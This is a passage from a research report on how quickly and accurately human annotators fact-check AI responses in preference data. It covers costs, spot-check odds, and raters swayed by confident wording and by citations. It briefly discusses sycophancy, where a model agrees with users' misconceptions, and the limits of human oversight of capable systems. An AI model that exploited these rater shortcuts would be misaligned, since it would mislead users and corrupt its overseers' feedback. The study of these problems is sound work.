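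Even when people have the source, they may differ on how much support is enough, especially if the claim is vague. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers judged whether the cited sources fully supported each of 80 claims in AI-written reports. They agreed with a language model's verdicts 69% of the time, and were stricter than the model in 85% of the disagreements. Agreement rose to 75% without the claims from one system, Elicit, which had often confused the researchers.

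### Claims that stay open and claims that change

The JSFactCheckBench annotators reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | All claims | Claims that answer the question directly |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 (48.6%) | 250 (51.8%) |
| Refuted | 250 (13.1%) | 70 (14.5%) |
| Not enough information | 559 (29.2%) | 140 (29.0%) |
| Impossible to evaluate | 175 (9.1%) | 23 (4.8%) |
| Total | 1,913 | 483 |

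All but two of the open claims stayed open because the candidate pages did not settle them, as with a claim that someone called Ohtani was born at 21:03 on a particular day. The other two had no candidate pages.

The 29% probably understates how often a single annotator would fail to reach a verdict. When one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and the others found none, Niwa and colleagues kept the verdict that had evidence. A claim therefore normally remained unresolved only if none of the three annotators found a passage that settled it.

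The quarter of claims that answered the question directly remained unresolved as often as the rest. If two responses give opposite answers and the evidence settles neither, the annotator still has to choose between them, and may have little to base the choice on except side details and style.

*Factcheck-Bench* left only 30 of its 661 claims (4.5%) unresolved. The two projects used different questions, but their search rules probably explain part of the gap. The *Factcheck-Bench* annotators could keep searching the open web, while those working on JSFactCheckBench had at most ten pages. A fixed set of pages limits the work on each claim but leaves more claims unresolved. The claims that the *Factcheck-Bench* annotators could not resolve even with open search concerned specialist subjects, such as genes and black holes, or little-known details, such as a company's revenue.

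Verdicts can also go out of date. Of the 85 questions in JSFactCheckBench, 39 (46%) have answers that can change, and 21 of these could change within a year. One asks whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. Each verdict therefore applies to a stated date, usually the day the researchers collected the evidence. For example, the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money is labelled "refuted" as of 15 February 2026.

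Without the date, a later annotator who reached a different verdict could not tell whether the first annotator had made a mistake or the rules had changed. Scientific findings also change. SciFact labels as true the claim that ADHD medicines do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, but Huang and colleagues point to newer research with longer follow-up that found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

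### Why careful annotators disagree

Min and colleagues hired freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, and gave a tenth of the biographies to two people each. The two agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. The researchers then sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fact has more than one reading | 21% | Gerhard Fischer patented a metal detector, but Alexander Graham Bell had invented one decades earlier. Is Fischer an inventor? |
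| The claim is subjective | 21% | The actor Chadwick Boseman became a pioneer |
| The source implies the fact but doesn't state it | 16% | The cricketer Jack Leach "has since" joined England's Test team, but since when is unclear |
| Annotators differ in strictness | 11% | Leach made his Test debut in March 2018. Wikipedia dates his call-up to that month, but not the debut itself |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | Tim Fischer became an ambassador in 2008 or 2009 |
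| Two people have similar names | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |
| An annotator made a mistake | 21% | Leach bats left-handed, according to a table on the England team's page |

The first four causes make up about 70% of the disagreements. In these cases, both annotators can read the same page correctly and still differ on whether it supports the claim. More careful annotation would mainly reduce the 21% of disagreements caused by mistakes. Resolving the debatable cases would require more detailed guidelines, for example on whether someone who patents an existing device counts as an inventor. Such cases are also likely to be more common outside biographies.

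High agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right, because two annotators can miss the same evidence or one can simply follow the other. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that a second annotator whose expertise was slightly off the topic often deferred to the first, which can raise agreement without improving accuracy. Even someone who specialised in reinforcement learning for language models was often slower and less accurate on a report about how such models retrieve documents.

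### How often experts are right

Huang and colleagues measured experts' accuracy directly by hiding claims with known answers among the ones the experts checked. The experts were PhD students with at least one first-author paper in the field they were judging. They wrote research questions, AI systems answered with long reports, and each expert chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. Experts had to pass the hidden test to receive full payment. Working alone, they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

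This figure mainly measures how often specialists accept plausible false statements in their own field, not their accuracy on ordinary claims. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained an error the researchers had planted, so an annotator who rejected everything would have scored 84%. Only about 27% of the reports' own claims turned out to be unsupported. Accepting plausible false statements is still a serious weakness when a check is meant to catch errors.

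The experts then reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI agents, without knowing how reliable the agents were. The experts' accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and 90.9% after three, as the agents improved. In the first round, experts corrected many of their own mistakes when the agent had the right answer, but none when the agent was also wrong. They rarely gave up a correct verdict for a wrong one. This suggests that they could usually recognise good evidence, and that finding it had been harder.

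Carefully checked datasets also contain mistakes. *Factcheck-Bench* used paired annotators and a third rater, yet the fact-checker that Huang and colleagues built disagreed with 36 of 200 sampled labels. After reviewing these cases, the researchers attributed 32 to problems with the labels or the claims. One claim was that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable", which is a matter of opinion. Another was that the convenience store chain Lawson was founded in 1975, which is true of the Japanese company, but the brand goes back to an American dairy shop of 1939.

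The researchers judged disputes involving their own system, so the figure of 32 may be too favourable to it. They also say many of the disputes are hard to settle because the dataset does not record why the annotators reached each verdict.

JSFactCheckBench records the passage that decided each verdict, which makes a second check much easier. Two new annotators were given 50 of its claims with these passages, and both agreed with the original verdict on 94% of them. This tests whether the passage justifies the verdict, but not whether another page would have overturned it.

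## How long checking takes, and what fits into one or five minutes

The time needed for a verified comparison can be written as a short formula:

total time = annotators × (reading time + claims × time per claim)

The time it takes to check each claim matters most, because two responses together often contain twenty claims or more. In published projects, this time ranges from about nine seconds to three minutes. A pair with 23 claims would therefore take less than four minutes to check at the fastest rate and over an hour at the slowest.

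### The cost of one pair

Niwa and colleagues reported in unusual detail the time and cost of annotating JSFactCheckBench, their dataset of claims from chatbot answers to questions about Japanese rumours. Three professional annotators each labelled 1,952 claims, producing 5,856 annotations in 294 hours for $14,632. That is about three minutes and $2.50 per annotation, or $7.50 per claim for all three annotators.

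Niwa and colleagues don't report how long it takes to check a pair of responses, because their annotators did not compare responses, but the time can be estimated from their figures. The average response contained 11.3 claims, so two responses contain 22.6. At three minutes per claim, one annotator needs about 68 minutes. Three annotators need 3.4 hours between them, which costs about $170. The three minutes include reading time, because annotators read the question and the full response for each claim.

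The dataset has two responses to each of 85 questions, so dividing the totals by 85 gives more direct estimates of 3.5 hours and $172 per pair. They are slightly higher because they include 39 claims that the researchers later removed as duplicates or unintelligible.

This estimate leaves out some costs. A language model split the responses into claims and wrote the search queries, three annotators had already checked 219 responses in a pilot study, and nobody had to choose the better response at the end. But a developer could spend less by using a single annotator, which would cost about $57 per pair, and by skipping claims irrelevant to the question.

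At this speed, checking the 29 claims in the Pisa passages would take 87 minutes, or 51 minutes without the twelve on which the responses agree or are compatible. The real figure is probably lower, since information about the tower is easier to find than information about subjects like planned changes to Japan's gift tax, which JSFactCheckBench includes.

The cost becomes hard to justify for a whole dataset. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons for WebGPT. At 3.4 hours each, these would have taken one person about 73,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work, and cost around $3.7 million.

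Ranking several responses at once reduces the checking time per pair. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank up to nine responses to a prompt. Checking nine responses would take one annotator about five hours, but the ranking yields 36 pairs, an average of 8.5 minutes per pair. However, a wrong verdict on one response can affect all eight pairs that include it.

### Ten seconds or three minutes per claim

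Checking biographies against Wikipedia is much faster. Min and colleagues paid their fact-checkers $15 to $25 an hour and spent $4 per biography, which implies 10 to 16 minutes to check an average of 34 claims. In the follow-up study by Chiang and Lee, annotators earned $2 per biography and took three to five minutes to check an average of 21 claims. The table gives the figures for one annotator, with the per-claim figures calculated from the published totals.

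| | Niwa and colleagues | Min and colleagues | Chiang and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | Up to ten web pages per claim | English Wikipedia | Wikipedia pages, supplied |
| Claims per response | 11.3 | 34 | 21 |
| Time per response | 34 minutes | 10–16 minutes | 3–5 minutes |
| Time per claim | 3 minutes | 17–28 seconds | 9–14 seconds |
| Price per claim | $2.50 | $0.12 | $0.10 |

Checking a claim in JSFactCheckBench took 6 to 11 times as long as checking one in Min and colleagues' study, and 13 to 21 times as long as in Chiang and Lee's. The difference in price is even larger, partly because Niwa and colleagues paid a professional annotation company about $50 per hour.

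Much of the difference in time comes from how often an annotator can reuse a page. All the claims in a biography usually concern one person, so an annotator can read that person's Wikipedia page once and use it to check 20 or 30 claims. In JSFactCheckBench, each claim came with its own list of pages, and the average page was listed for fewer than two claims, so the annotators had to keep starting on new material.

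Chiang and Lee's claims were also easier to confirm. The models had written the biographies from Wikipedia passages supplied in the prompt, sometimes copying whole sentences, and Wikipedia supported between 92% and 98% of the claims. An annotator could often match the wording. In JSFactCheckBench, the evidence supported only 49% of the claims, and another 29% remained unresolved. Unresolved claims take longer to check because an annotator can stop at the first page that settles a claim, but has to go through every page on the list to conclude that none does.

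The annotators in JSFactCheckBench also had more to write down than Chiang and Lee's, who mainly chose between "supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant". They recorded the verdict, the claim's importance, the deciding passage and the time of each annotation. If the claim was false, they also marked the smallest part that would have to change to make it true. A verified comparison needs a record that a second person can check, so the time it takes is likely to be closer to that of JSFactCheckBench, at least for questions that can't be answered from a single page.

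Speed may also have made the verdicts less consistent. Chiang and Lee's annotators agreed on 74% to 85% of claims, depending on the model, compared with 88% to 96% in Min and colleagues' study. However, Chiang and Lee's annotators had a harder task, because they first had to work out which of several people with the same name a biography described.

### What fits into one minute and five minutes

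An annotator also needs time to read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured reading time for 300 people recruited online. The text on their screens was blurred until they moved the mouse over it, so the mouse movements showed what each person read and for how long.

Participants read about 180 to 190 words a minute, spending an average of 0.32 to 0.34 seconds on each word. A typical item had an 84-word prompt and two responses of 142 and 130 words, so reading all of it at this speed would take just under two minutes. Some participants complained that the mouse slowed them down, so reading on a normal screen is probably a little faster. But chatbot responses are often much longer than 140 words.

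Once annotators have read the text, they choose very quickly. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, asked online workers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. Workers clicked a button when they finished reading, so the study could time reading and choosing separately. A judgement took 34 seconds on average, of which the choice took less than two. Some workers had surely decided before they clicked, so the two seconds don't cover all of their thinking. Still, almost all the time spent on a plain preference goes to reading, and checking facts would take additional time.

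A one-minute time window therefore closes before the annotator has finished reading a typical pair. A five-minute window leaves about three minutes for checking:

| Speed of checking | Claims checked in one minute, if reading took no time | Claims checked in five minutes, after two minutes of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Niwa and colleagues (3 minutes per claim) | 0 | 1 |
| Min and colleagues (17–28 seconds) | 2–3 | 6–10 |
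| Chiang and Lee (9–14 seconds) | 4–7 | 12–21 |

Five minutes can be enough to check a dozen easy claims if one familiar page covers them. For example, an annotator with a good encyclopaedia article about the Pisa tower could check its height, storeys, bells and construction dates in a few minutes. Checking the possible sabotage would probably take longer, because an article that doesn't mention it neither confirms it nor rules it out.

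For harder subjects, five minutes is too short to check even the most important claims. An average pair in JSFactCheckBench had between five and six claims that answered the question directly. At three minutes each, checking them would take 17 minutes, without checking any of the supporting details.

### The odds of a spot check

An annotator who can't check every claim can check a sample. Suppose a pair contains n claims, k of them false, and the annotator picks m claims at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one false claim is:

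P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only true claims, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of finding an error.

The average pair in JSFactCheckBench had about 23 claims, and the annotators found three of them false. The next table shows the chances for a pair of this size with different numbers of false claims, using the sample sizes from the five-minute column above.

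| Claims checked out of 23 | 1 false claim | 3 false claims | 5 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 13% | 22% |
| 6 | 26% | 62% | 82% |
| 12 | 52% | 91% | 99% |
| 21 | 91% | 100% | 100% |

With three false claims, an annotator with time for only one check will miss all of them 87% of the time. An annotator with time for twelve checks will find at least one 91% of the time. These figures assume that the annotator judges every checked claim correctly, so the real chances of finding a false claim are lower.

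Finding one error settles the comparison only if the other response has none. Findeis and colleagues met this condition in their test pairs by altering facts in only one response of each pair. In an ordinary pair, both responses may contain errors, and an annotator who stops at the first error may reject the more accurate response. The chance of finding all three false claims is 1% with six checks, 12% with 12 and 75% with 21.

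Annotators can improve their chances of finding an error by checking where errors are most likely. Min and colleagues found that all three models they tested made less accurate claims near the end of a biography than near the beginning. Biographies of obscure people were also much less accurate, with ChatGPT's score falling from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known.

However, people left to themselves tend to read the end of a response least carefully. Participants in De Langis and colleagues' study rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. They often seem to have decided partway through. Deciding early saves time when one response is obviously worse, but it means annotators give the least attention to the end, where Min and colleagues found the most errors.

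### How long annotators take in practice

Each WebGPT comparison took ten minutes on average, even with references supplied. The 56 contractors, mostly university graduates, earned an hourly wage and had passed a paid trial of a few hours. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge the usual advice to keep labelling tasks quick and repeatable, but they saw no straightforward way to break this one into much simpler parts.

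The full procedure probably took longer than ten minutes, since most of its steps were usually optional. With 22.6 claims per pair, ten minutes would allow 27 seconds to check each claim and leave no time for reading.

For one evaluation, Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with popular Reddit answers, which usually have no references, so they removed the references from WebGPT's answers too. They told a new group of contractors to use a search engine for any claim that wasn't obvious to them. Two other rules limited the work. Contractors were not to open links in the answers, and an answer counted as accurate if it had been accurate at any time in the previous ten years. Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were therefore all valid answers to a question about the current US president. Nakano and colleagues trusted this evaluation less than their main one, partly because checking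 an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

Butenko's *Modeling human preference* describes a more recent project that did require annotators to check facts and give sources. Experienced annotators compared 1,242 pairs of responses for a public research competition. They judged relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality separately, and wrote two or three sentences to explain each choice. A pair took 10 to 15 minutes on average.

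At three minutes per claim, fifteen minutes would cover five claims, with no time left for reading or for writing five explanations. Some of the prompts were probably easy to check, such as one about caring for a wooden table. Annotators were also told to skip any pair that would take more than 30 minutes or that required university-level knowledge. This rule lowers the average time but removes the pairs that need the most checking, so the dataset provides little evidence of how people judge difficult material.

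Comparisons can take five minutes even when there are no facts to check. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, each about 450 words long, choosing the better story overall and on five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, and individual students' medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. With factual articles of the same length, a five-minute limit would have left most of the students no time to check anything.

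Commercial projects seldom publish their time limits, so most of what outsiders know comes from workers and leaked documents. Business Insider's *Google's ChatGPT rival is trained by workers who are under pressure* (2023) summarises a Bloomberg investigation into contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. Instruction documents set deadlines as short as three minutes, and some contractors earned as little as $14 an hour. Typical deadlines may have been longer, and the three-minute deadline may have applied to short answers. The Bloomberg article, Alba's *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (2023), quotes a contractor who said that a "culture of fear" was harming the quality of the work.

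Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (2025) reproduces a Guardian report on people who rated Gemini's answers for the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater initially had 30 minutes per task. About six months later, the limit fell to 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each. The rater began to doubt the quality of the work, and therefore the reliability of the AI. This is one person's account, and other raters may have had different limits.

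Halving a time limit cuts the time left for checking by more than half, because reading takes as long as before. Reading two 500-word responses at 180 words a minute would take about five and a half minutes. A 30-minute limit would leave over 24 minutes for checking, and a 15-minute limit about nine and a half. At three minutes per claim, a rater could check three claims within the shorter limit instead of eight.

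A fixed payment per task can work like a time limit. Chiang and Lee paid $2 per biography, which came to $40 an hour for an annotator who took three minutes and $24 for one who took five. An annotator who spent three minutes on each of the 21 claims would have earned less than $2 an hour. Nakano and colleagues avoided this problem by paying for hours worked.

### Seconds or minutes

People who work on AI safety have disagreed about how carefully annotators judge responses. In *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum about whether RLHF rewards models for the right things, one contributor dismissed the method as hiring online workers to "think for like a few seconds" about what the AI is doing.

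A researcher from the WebGPT project objected that this was mostly wrong. WebGPT's contractors had a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial, and spent ten minutes on each comparison with the help of references. The researcher estimated that using this process instead of a few seconds of judgement from online workers took about a third of the total effort on WebGPT, or about two thirds including the work on references. Some projects did use quick, low-quality feedback, the researcher said, but mainly in experiments on other parts of the method.

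The critic conceded that "seconds" was wrong and that the difference mattered, but still thought ten minutes counted as thinking about a problem for a few minutes. The critic also doubted that contractors hired through specialist firms differed much from workers on general crowdsourcing sites. Both agreed that the annotators of the time would be unable to supervise much more capable systems.

The researcher was right about WebGPT, and "a few seconds" does describe some early work, such as the video clips Christiano and colleagues used. But WebGPT was unusually careful, and even its ten minutes is only about a seventh of the 68 minutes one annotator would need at JSFactCheckBench's speed. Ten minutes is long enough to read two answers and look at their references, but usually too short to research the claims independently.

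### Whether more time gives better labels

In records of annotation time, annotators who take longer often appear to make worse choices. In de Langis and colleagues' data, annotators who disagreed with each other read more slowly than those who agreed (0.338 seconds per word compared with 0.315) and moved back and forth between the two responses more often.

Slower judgements probably show less agreement because difficult pairs take longer and also cause more disagreement. Suppose annotators spend two minutes on easy pairs and agree 90% of the time, but spend six minutes on hard pairs and agree 60% of the time. Agreement will be lower on the slower judgements even if every extra minute on a hard pair helped. If the extra time did help, cutting the limit to two minutes would make the labels worse.

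How annotators use the time also seems to matter. Rereading a passage was more common among annotators who agreed, while switching back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues interpret the first as careful review and the second as indecision. But these are only correlations, and agreement does not show that a choice was correct. The participants were judging helpfulness and were not told to look anything up.

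Comparing different kinds of task doesn't settle the question either. Hui and Berberich's workers took 34 seconds to compare two pages and 24 seconds to grade one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between workers was 0.50 for comparisons and 0.17 for grades. The available answers mattered more than the extra ten seconds, because another group took almost as long over comparisons but could also call a tie, and their agreement was only 0.25.

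The story study avoids one of these problems because all seven students judged the same 60 pairs, so the fast readers did not get easier ones. Leaving out the fastest student changed the overall results by only two to four percentage points, about as much as leaving out some of the slower ones. However, this student was a professional reader, and there is no correct answer to which of two stories is better. The students agreed with each other only 54% of the time, barely more than chance, despite spending several minutes on each pair.

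To isolate the effect of time limits, researchers would have to randomly assign annotators to different limits, give them the same factual pairs, and count the errors each group missed. The test set from Findeis and colleagues would suit this because they know which facts they altered.

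## What annotators go by when they do not check

Annotators who have no time to check a response, or are not told to, still have to submit a label. They then rely on what they already know and on surface cues, which are features such as confidence, length or polish that affect their judgement but have no bearing on truth.

### Labels that nobody meant to fact-check

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a large preference dataset that Anthropic collected on this basis. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked, saw two responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, and chose which workers to keep by the quality of their writing, without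 testing their labels.

Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, though the paper mentions this only in passing and gives no count. Checking a link takes seconds, so workers who don't do it are unlikely to spend minutes researching a factual claim.

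How workers were paid may have played a part. About 80% of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers earn a fixed amount per task. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very careful work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour.

When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only 63% of the time. Missed errors and the freedom to define helpfulness could each explain some of the disagreement. However, Bai and colleagues were not relying on these labels to make models honest, because they thought other techniques might do that better.

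Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, barred crowdworkers from consulting outside sources because they wanted to know how well people can supervise a model on unfamiliar subjects. They were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. They gathered 266 misconceptions, about half from a test set and a podcast on health myths and the rest from GPT-4. For each one, a model wrote a persuasive paragraph agreeing with the misconception and another explaining why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers chose the better response in each pair, making 1,330 comparisons in total.

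The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. One of the easiest was that climate change is a hoax, and one of the hardest was that a tangent touches a curve at exactly one point. Most people have heard the first disputed, but someone who has forgotten their school mathematics has little to go on for the second except which paragraph sounds right.

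The experiment's false paragraphs were unusually persuasive, because the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. An ordinary wrong answer would probably fool fewer people. But the two paragraphs disagreed about a single claim, so the workers knew which claim to judge. In an ordinary pair, the error may be one of twenty claims, and the other response may not mention the subject.

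The difficulty levels are also approximate, as they came from the probability that the model Claude 2 gave to each misconception. Sharma and colleagues also warn that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.

### Confident wording

Confidence is the surface cue with the clearest measurements. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used four hidden instructions to vary the style: sound cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic; be authoritative and persuasive; use simple language; and use complex language. The 1,500 responses included some written without any style instruction.

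Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained a factual error. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models actually made, the researchers also checked 300 responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Style instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
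| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers in every style, and the gap was widest for confident responses. The error rate they reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious responses, but less than a tenth of it for confident ones. Confident responses looked the most accurate to the crowdworkers and cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the opposite. A developer who used the crowdworkers' verdicts to choose between a cautious and a confident response would therefore tend to reward the less accurate style.

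The cautious responses probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language, which might also have impressed people, had little effect on how the crowdworkers judged factual accuracy.

The guidelines asked these crowdworkers to use Wikipedia or Google to check whether any facts were wrong. But they earned £0.60 per pair, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both responses and judge each response for several kinds of error, including repetition and irrelevance, so they could not have had much time to search.

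The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. If the researchers spread their 300 responses evenly over the five styles, each of their rates comes from 60 responses at most, and changing two or three verdicts would shift it by several points. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their verdicts as not strictly unbiased. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

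An earlier experiment in the same study suggests how first impressions affect judgements of factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues occasionally showed workers a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but their statements were no more likely to be false, and workers still marked them down for factual errors. The workers may have decided a response was bad and then assumed it was bad in other ways too.

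### What else predicts a choice

Hosking and colleagues also measured how much each kind of error affects an overall judgement. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 responses, and a separate group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters may notice every refusal but few of the false statements, which would explain the difference. Agreement between workers fits this explanation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, the lowest of all the error types.

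Confidence and quality ratings rose together, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect correlation). This doesn't prove that confidence caused the higher ratings, since a good answer may also sound more assured. People also liked longer responses, until the text became repetitive.

Errors affected workers' overall ratings more when the workers had to look for errors before giving one. Part of the problem is therefore attention, and the order of the questions can change a label even when nobody does any research.

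Sharma and colleagues looked for such influences in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more authoritative, friendlier or closer to the user's own views. They then fitted a formula much like the Bradley–Terry model, with features in place of scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

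Each φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature. The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

With everything else equal, having more of any one feature shifted a response's chance of winning by only about six percentage points at most. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and an authoritative tone was stronger still in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped a response win, so the labels carry some information about accuracy. However, GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful by reading the text, and it may have been responding to some of the same cues as the crowdworkers.

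The crowdworkers in this dataset judged replies to their own messages. A worker with a mistaken belief would find a response more convincing if it shared that belief. An annotator judging someone else's conversation has less of a stake in it, which is one reason the experiment on misconceptions may understate the problem.

### When style gives no help

In all these studies, the style of a response could lead people to the right judgement or the wrong one. Findeis and colleagues removed most of that influence from their test pairs, in which one response contains planted errors. A small model, GPT-4o mini, wrote both responses at a setting that keeps its answers similar, and most responses were about five sentences long. The researchers also corrected any obvious mistakes they noticed in the response without planted errors.

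Out of every 100 judgements, the annotators picked the more accurate response about 63 times, picked the one with planted errors about 19 times, and called a tie 18 times. When they chose a winner, they were right about 77% of the time.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the annotators knew which response was worse. If they either called a tie or guessed whenever they missed the errors, and half of their guesses were right, the 19 wrong choices would imply about 19 correct guesses. That would leave 44 correct choices in which they had recognised an error. On this assumption, the annotators missed the planted errors more often than they found them, although finding one was usually enough to choose correctly.

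The estimate would be too low if the responses treated as accurate contained errors, because some of the 19 choices counted as wrong may then have been reasonable. Findeis and colleagues corrected the errors they noticed but did not verify every claim, so they describe these responses only as likely to be more accurate.

The annotators were not experts, so lack of knowledge could explain why they missed so much just as well as the time limits and fatigue that Findeis and colleagues suspect. The study also doesn't show how experts would do, though the specialists whom Huang and colleagues tested on hidden claims in their own fields also accepted many false statements.

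The 77% accuracy is also not a reliable estimate for ordinary pairs. Annotators who follow style will do better than 77% when the better-written response is also the more accurate one, but they may do worse than chance when a confident response contains the errors.

AI annotators have similar trouble when they can't look anything up. GPT-4o picked the correct response in 63% of these pairs when just asked which was better, and in 78% when a longer prompt made it write its own answer first. Web search raised the figures to about 80%.

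### Citations that few people open

Citations are meant to make checking easier, but they can also reassure readers who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025) with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted its answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Some participants saw citations to search results relevant to the answer, while others saw links taken at random from other people's questions.

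Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants used the mouse to check a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. Hovering over a citation revealed its web address, so even these checks need not have involved reading the page. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, but Ding and colleagues can't say whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they were already suspicious.

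*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger randomised experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read AI-generated search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references raised their trust just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. The two experiments differ on whether bad links reduce trust in an answer, perhaps because a link about a different subject looks wrong at a glance, whereas an invented one can look suitable.

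Both experiments measured trust in one answer at a time. Evidence on choices between two answers comes from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. They ran a public website where people put questions to two anonymous AI search systems and voted for the better response, and they collected about 12,000 votes. To measure the effect of citations, they added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

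P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + βd)))

Here d is the difference in the number of citations, adjusted to a common scale, and β measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. For about 800 conversations, a language model also read the cited pages and judged whether each one supported the claim attached to it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. β was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If two systems are otherwise equal, a one-unit increase in d for either kind raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect in either direction.

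These are correlations, because Miroyan and colleagues did not vary the citations while keeping the text the same. A system that cites many pages may also give fuller answers. Their voters were members of the public asking their own questions, and nobody had asked them to check facts. But the near-identical values are hard to explain if many voters were opening the links, and the randomised experiments make it more plausible that the citations themselves had some influence.

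More citations do not always seem to help a response win. In the *Search Arena* data, voters tended to mark down responses that cited Wikipedia, possibly because its articles were too broad or out of date for the question. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) analysed conversations in which both responses cited news. It found that longer responses still tended to win, but the number of citations no longer predicted the winner, and neither did the quality of the news sources.

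Researchers judging scientific answers seem to be more discriminating. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar voting platform for scientific questions, they preferred responses whose citations were relevant and attached to the right claims. Length also had less than half the effect it had in *Search Arena* (0.141 against 0.33).

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers who had access to the sources. A response with more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win per standard deviation, while one that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. The researchers' experience may explain the contrast with the public, but so may the questions and the easy access to sources.

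A smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level expertise showed the same pattern. These annotators also penalised responses whose numbered citations did not match the reference list, by about 10 points. Noticing a missing reference takes care but doesn't require opening a source. Length had about twice as large an effect in this dataset, favouring the longer response by 21 points. Hou and colleagues warn that experts also use shortcuts when they judge citations, and that many projects never tell annotators how to judge them.

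## What wrong labels do to the trained model

Annotators who rely on surface cues will mislabel some pairs. The harm to the trained model depends on how many errors they make, but even more on whether those errors are random or consistent. Consistent errors teach the reward model something false, while random errors mostly weaken what it learns.

### Random errors

Suppose that careful annotators would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that a share e of the labels then flips at random. The share of labels for A becomes:

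p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The first term covers labels for A that stay the same, and the second covers labels for B that flip to A. If p is 95% and e is 23%, p′ is about 74%. That error rate is realistic. Findeis and colleagues' annotators were wrong about 23% of the time when they picked a winner, although their errors may not have been random.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 95% preference implies a reward gap of about 2.9, and a 74% preference implies a gap of about 1.1. The reward model still ranks A above B, but by much less. Rearranging the formula shows why the order survives:

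p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

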